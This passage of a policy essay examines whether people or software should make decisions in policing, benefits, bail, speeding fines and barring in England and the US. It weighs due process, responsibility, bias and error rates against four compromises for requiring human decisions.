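But naming a person responsible for a decision does not guarantee that anyone can explain it. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes testimony in an Oregon case by an officer of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. The officer said that a raid had been based on a lead from ELITE, a Palantir tool that gives a confidence score for a person's address. He did not know what data the recommendation came from, so the court could not learn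 the reasons for it even with him there to testify.

Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, argue that people should be held responsible for a decision only to the extent that they had the power to make it. If officers have to use a tool and cannot check it for discrimination, their employer cannot fairly blame them when it discriminates. Managers chose the tool, programmers built it and other people tested it. If nobody has settled which of them is responsible for a wrong decision, there is a "responsibility vacuum". Putting a reviewer's name on the decision hides this problem but does not settle who is responsible.

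The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often put a person into an automated process without specifying what that person is there to do. A reviewer who is supposed to correct errors needs time and information, which are unnecessary if the reviewer is only there to sign the decision and take the blame.

An agency that relies on people to catch software's mistakes can also discourage them from disagreeing with it, as Nevada's plan for rulings on unemployment benefits shows. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), software would recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim, and a human referee would review the recommendation. A referee who agreed would sign the decision, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Such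 investigations could reveal faults in the software, but they also make it easier to sign than to disagree.

These problems are a reason to hold senior officials responsible for the systems they buy, but they do not relieve front-line officers of all responsibility. A detective who cannot check how a face-matching system works can still check where the suspect was on the day of the crime. Adensamer and Klausner themselves worry about moving responsibility further from individual officers, because it is already hard to discipline police for discrimination.

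### Reasons and a hearing

In American law, due process usually requires the government to tell people what it intends to do to them and to let an impartial person hear their objections. Citron argues that automation undermines both protections. Some systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind a result, so the agency cannot explain it. Automation bias may also sway the official who hears the objections.

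Laperruque makes a similar argument about the police. In a free society, police need evidence of wrongdoing before they act against someone, and people can challenge that evidence only if they know what it is. "Synthetic suspicion", in which police use AI to justify a stop, raid or arrest, threatens both the requirement for evidence and people's ability to challenge it. The US Border Patrol, for example, uses software to search licence plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flag cars for officers to stop. Some drivers learned the real reason for a stop only through their own inquiries or a court case. Another federal programme flags people because of their financial activity.

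Huq doubts that human decisions meet this standard either. Officers often stop people in the street without explaining why, and the Supreme Court rejects most appeals without giving reasons. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. A hearing can also be humiliating if a hurried official takes a dislike to the person. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm.

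The comparison with street stops is a poor defence of automated suspicion, because if officers already stop people without good reasons, hidden software makes the problem worse. But a rule requiring a human decision would not have prevented the stops Laperruque describes, because human officers carried them out. Some of Citron's remedies would do more than such a rule. She wants systems to record the facts and rules used at every step, and she wants hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's findings.

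Huq does accept a narrower objection, which is especially relevant to criminal records. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Smith and others, he explains that statistics about a group can be good enough for making predictions but not for assigning blame. Suppose 95 of the 100 people who left a shop by the back door during a power cut had stolen something. Any one of them is probably a thief, but the figure counts against a woman who used that door whether or not she stole anything. If the police punished everyone who used it, she would gain nothing by being honest. A film of her putting a watch in her bag is better evidence, because it would have looked different if she had left the watch on the shelf.

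This objection concerns the kind of evidence used, not whether a person or software weighs it, since people can rely on statistics and software can examine footage. It implies that a risk score should never count as proof that somebody committed an offence, however accurate its forecasts are.

### Retail and wholesale bias

Adensamer and Klausner distinguish the "retail bias" of an individual official from the "wholesale bias" of a system that makes or shapes decisions for a whole organisation. They imagine a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. A caseworker who handles 12 cases a day, 250 days a year, affects about 3,000 people a year. If 30 offices with ten caseworkers each must all use software with the same bias, up to 900,000 people are affected. The bias can therefore do much more harm in software than in one caseworker, and people can't avoid the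 software as they might avoid the caseworker.

The comparison is a little unfair to software, because the other 299 caseworkers will have biases too. Suppose that people and software each get 2% of the 900,000 cases wrong, or 18,000 cases. The mistakes may still fall on different people. If human mistakes are random, somebody who has ten cases over a lifetime has about an 18% chance of suffering at least one mistake and almost no chance of suffering ten. If the software always gets the same 2% of people wrong, they suffer ten mistakes each and everybody else suffers none. In practice, human mistakes are not random. If most officers share a prejudice, their individual biases can harm the same people almost as consistently as biased software would.

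The main reply is that a fault in a central system is also easier to correct. Citron describes a benefits system in Colorado that unlawfully applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Once programmers correct such a fault, every later patient benefits at almost no extra cost. Retraining hundreds of caseworkers would take longer and might not work.

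Citron thinks American courts underestimate this benefit. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court deciding whether someone should get an extra safeguard weighs that person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a software fault that costs each claimant $1,000. The fee is far more than one claimant would save, but if the same fault would affect 10,000 claimants, finding it would save them $10 million in total.

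Central correction works only if somebody looks for the fault, and Citron warns that agencies may look for only one kind. If a terrorist boards a plane, officials may examine the software behind the no-fly list, but they probably won't if the software flags a four-year-old. Fixing only the errors that let terrorists through would bias the system towards false alarms. Individual complaints can reveal faults that an agency has no incentive to find, as a driver's dashcam footage did with the English speed cameras.

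### Flawed people and slow decisions

Much of the case for automation is based on the failings of the people it would replace. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that agencies should compare software with their current officials and use whichever works better. Software will sometimes do better, so a general requirement for human decisions would sometimes preserve the worse option. Their summary for The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), lists human weaknesses including poor memory, tiredness, and racial and gender bias. They do not assume that software is always better. An agency would need a precise goal and up-to-date data, and would have to test whether the system improved on existing decisions.

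The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that human judgement is inconsistent as well as biased, according to Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025). For example, two officers may give similar suspects different outcomes, or one officer may do so on different days.

Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) describes how Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Huq cites this research to support the view that software often makes fewer errors than people when both can do the task. He also cites a study of domestic violence cases by Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes, who designed HART. They estimated that using machine forecasts could cut the proportion of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%.

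The domestic violence figure is an estimate of what would happen if software made the decisions. The Dane County bail trial supports the opposite conclusion, because automatically following its tool would have led to more unnecessary demands for cash bail than the commissioners made. Whether software or an official performs better depends on the tool and on what else the official knows.

Bail also suits software unusually well because researchers can later check whether a released defendant offended, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether a shoplifter deserved a caution. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that arguments for automation based on human error overlook the emotional and moral considerations involved in judging people. Huq would likewise exclude machines from decisions where there is nothing measurable to predict.

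Another argument against requiring a human decision is that it adds cost and delay. Huq cites the judge Henry Friendly, who reasoned that public resources are limited, so at some point an extra safeguard costs much more than it is worth. Coglianese and Lai give the example of the American tax agency, which in early 2022 had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and hoped to hire up to 10,000 people to help clear it. Delay can also hurt the accused, because a suspect who waits months for a person to decide may have an open case on background checks throughout.

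Whether this justifies automation depends on which work the software replaces. Software can find documents faster without weakening anyone's judgement. But Nevada hoped to have software analyse the evidence and recommend the result, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee probably can't read a hearing transcript in five minutes, so much of the time saved could come from skipping the careful reading that makes a human decision valuable.

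### Four compromises

Several compromises would require a person to make some decisions and let software make others. The table shows how four of them would apply to a speeding fine, a caution, an arrest and a barring decision in England. It does not cover whether current law would allow these results.

| Compromise | Speeding fine | Caution | Arrest | Barring decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate only decisions that help the person | Software may cancel a fine but not issue one | Unclear, because a caution is better than a trial but worse than no action | Software may clear a suspect but not order an arrest | Software may close a case but not bar anyone |
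| Automate small and reversible penalties | Software may decide, unless the driver could lose a licence | Person required | Person required | Person required |
| Require a person for any entry an employer can see | Software may usually decide | Person required | Software may usually decide | Person required |
| Allow automation with a fast appeal | Software may decide | Software may decide, but the suspect has already admitted the offence | Software may decide, but the appeal comes after the arrest | Software may decide, but the timing of the appeal creates a risk for one side |

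**Automating only decisions that help the person concerned** works well for sealing old records, where a mistake in the person's favour can usually be corrected. It also works for traffic cameras that clear most drivers and leave the rest to human reviewers. But a decision that helps one person can harm another. For example, if software wrongly closes a referral to bar a care worker, residents of the worker's next care home are put at risk.

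One compromise is to require human review only of decisions that harm the suspect, but whether a decision is harmful depends on the alternative. A caution helps a suspect who would otherwise go to court and harms one who would otherwise have faced no police action. Durham's Checkpoint programme helped the suspects it accepted, so this compromise might have let software select them, but the same selection left the others facing prosecution or a caution. Huq also argues that if only harmful decisions are reviewed, reviewers will sometimes let off people whom the software had correctly identified, and nobody will look for the people it missed.

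**Automating small and reversible penalties** is similar in principle to automatic online convictions, which Parliament limited to offences that carry no prison sentence. The approach is sensible for most speeding fines. However, a penalty that is trivial for an office worker can make a delivery driver lose his job if the points take away his licence. The software would need data on a driver's earlier points, and perhaps his occupation, to identify which penalties are small.

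Officials may also choose not to reverse a penalty even when they can. South Australia's police withdrew unpaid speeding fines but did not refund the ones that drivers had already paid. After an arrest, the police can delete the record and a court can award damages, but neither can undo a night in a cell, so even a brief arrest would need a human decision.

**Requiring a person to decide on any entry an employer can see** addresses harm to employment directly, and it clearly covers cautions and barring. It produces odd results for arrests. Most English employers cannot see an arrest that led to no further action, so software could order such an arrest, even though a chief officer might disclose it on an enhanced certificate years later. In an American state with rap back, the employer may hear about the arrest immediately, so a person would have to order it. Protection from a wrongful arrest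 should not depend on who can read about it afterwards. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with speeding, because an employer who hires drivers may check their penalty points when other employers would not.

The rule can also require a human decision where there is little to decide. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) must bar people with certain convictions without considering any arguments. A caseworker who approved these entries would mostly add delay, but could usefully check that the conviction belonged to the right person.

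**Allowing automation with a fast appeal** lets software act first, provided that the person affected can quickly get a human decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to general regulation. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argues that people need a meaningful chance to challenge harmful decisions based on mistaken scores, and that regulators should be able to test the scoring systems.

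Huq objects that the people who appeal may not be the ones with good cases. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for housing assistance because of an error that was discovered only when one official looked into it. He then imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", people the software correctly turned down who appeal anyway. Officials would struggle to tell the two groups apart, and Huq thinks wealth, knowledge or social class would predict who appealed. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the human treatment that elites receive while other people get automated decisions.

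In an invented example, software fines 10,000 drivers for speeding, of whom 1,000 are innocent. Suppose 400 of the innocent drivers and 900 of the guilty ones appeal. If reviewers clear 80% of the innocent appellants and wrongly clear 10% of the guilty ones, they cancel 320 bad fines and 90 good ones. That is worthwhile, but 680 innocent drivers still pay, including 600 who never appealed. A faster process would help those 600 only if it persuaded some of them to appeal.

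The compromise is harder to apply to more serious decisions. A suspect has to admit the offence to receive a caution, so anyone appealing a caution would already have confessed, and an innocent person might have done so just to go home. Police usually have to make arrests without warning, because a guilty suspect might otherwise run away, so even an appeal within hours would come after officers had taken the person from home or work.

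The risks of automated barring depend on whether the bar takes effect before the appeal. If software barred a care worker immediately, without the usual eight weeks to respond, and a person heard her appeal within a week, she might not have time to get rotas and witness statements from the employer that had dismissed her. If the bar waited until the appeal was over, a dangerous worker could take another job in the meantime.
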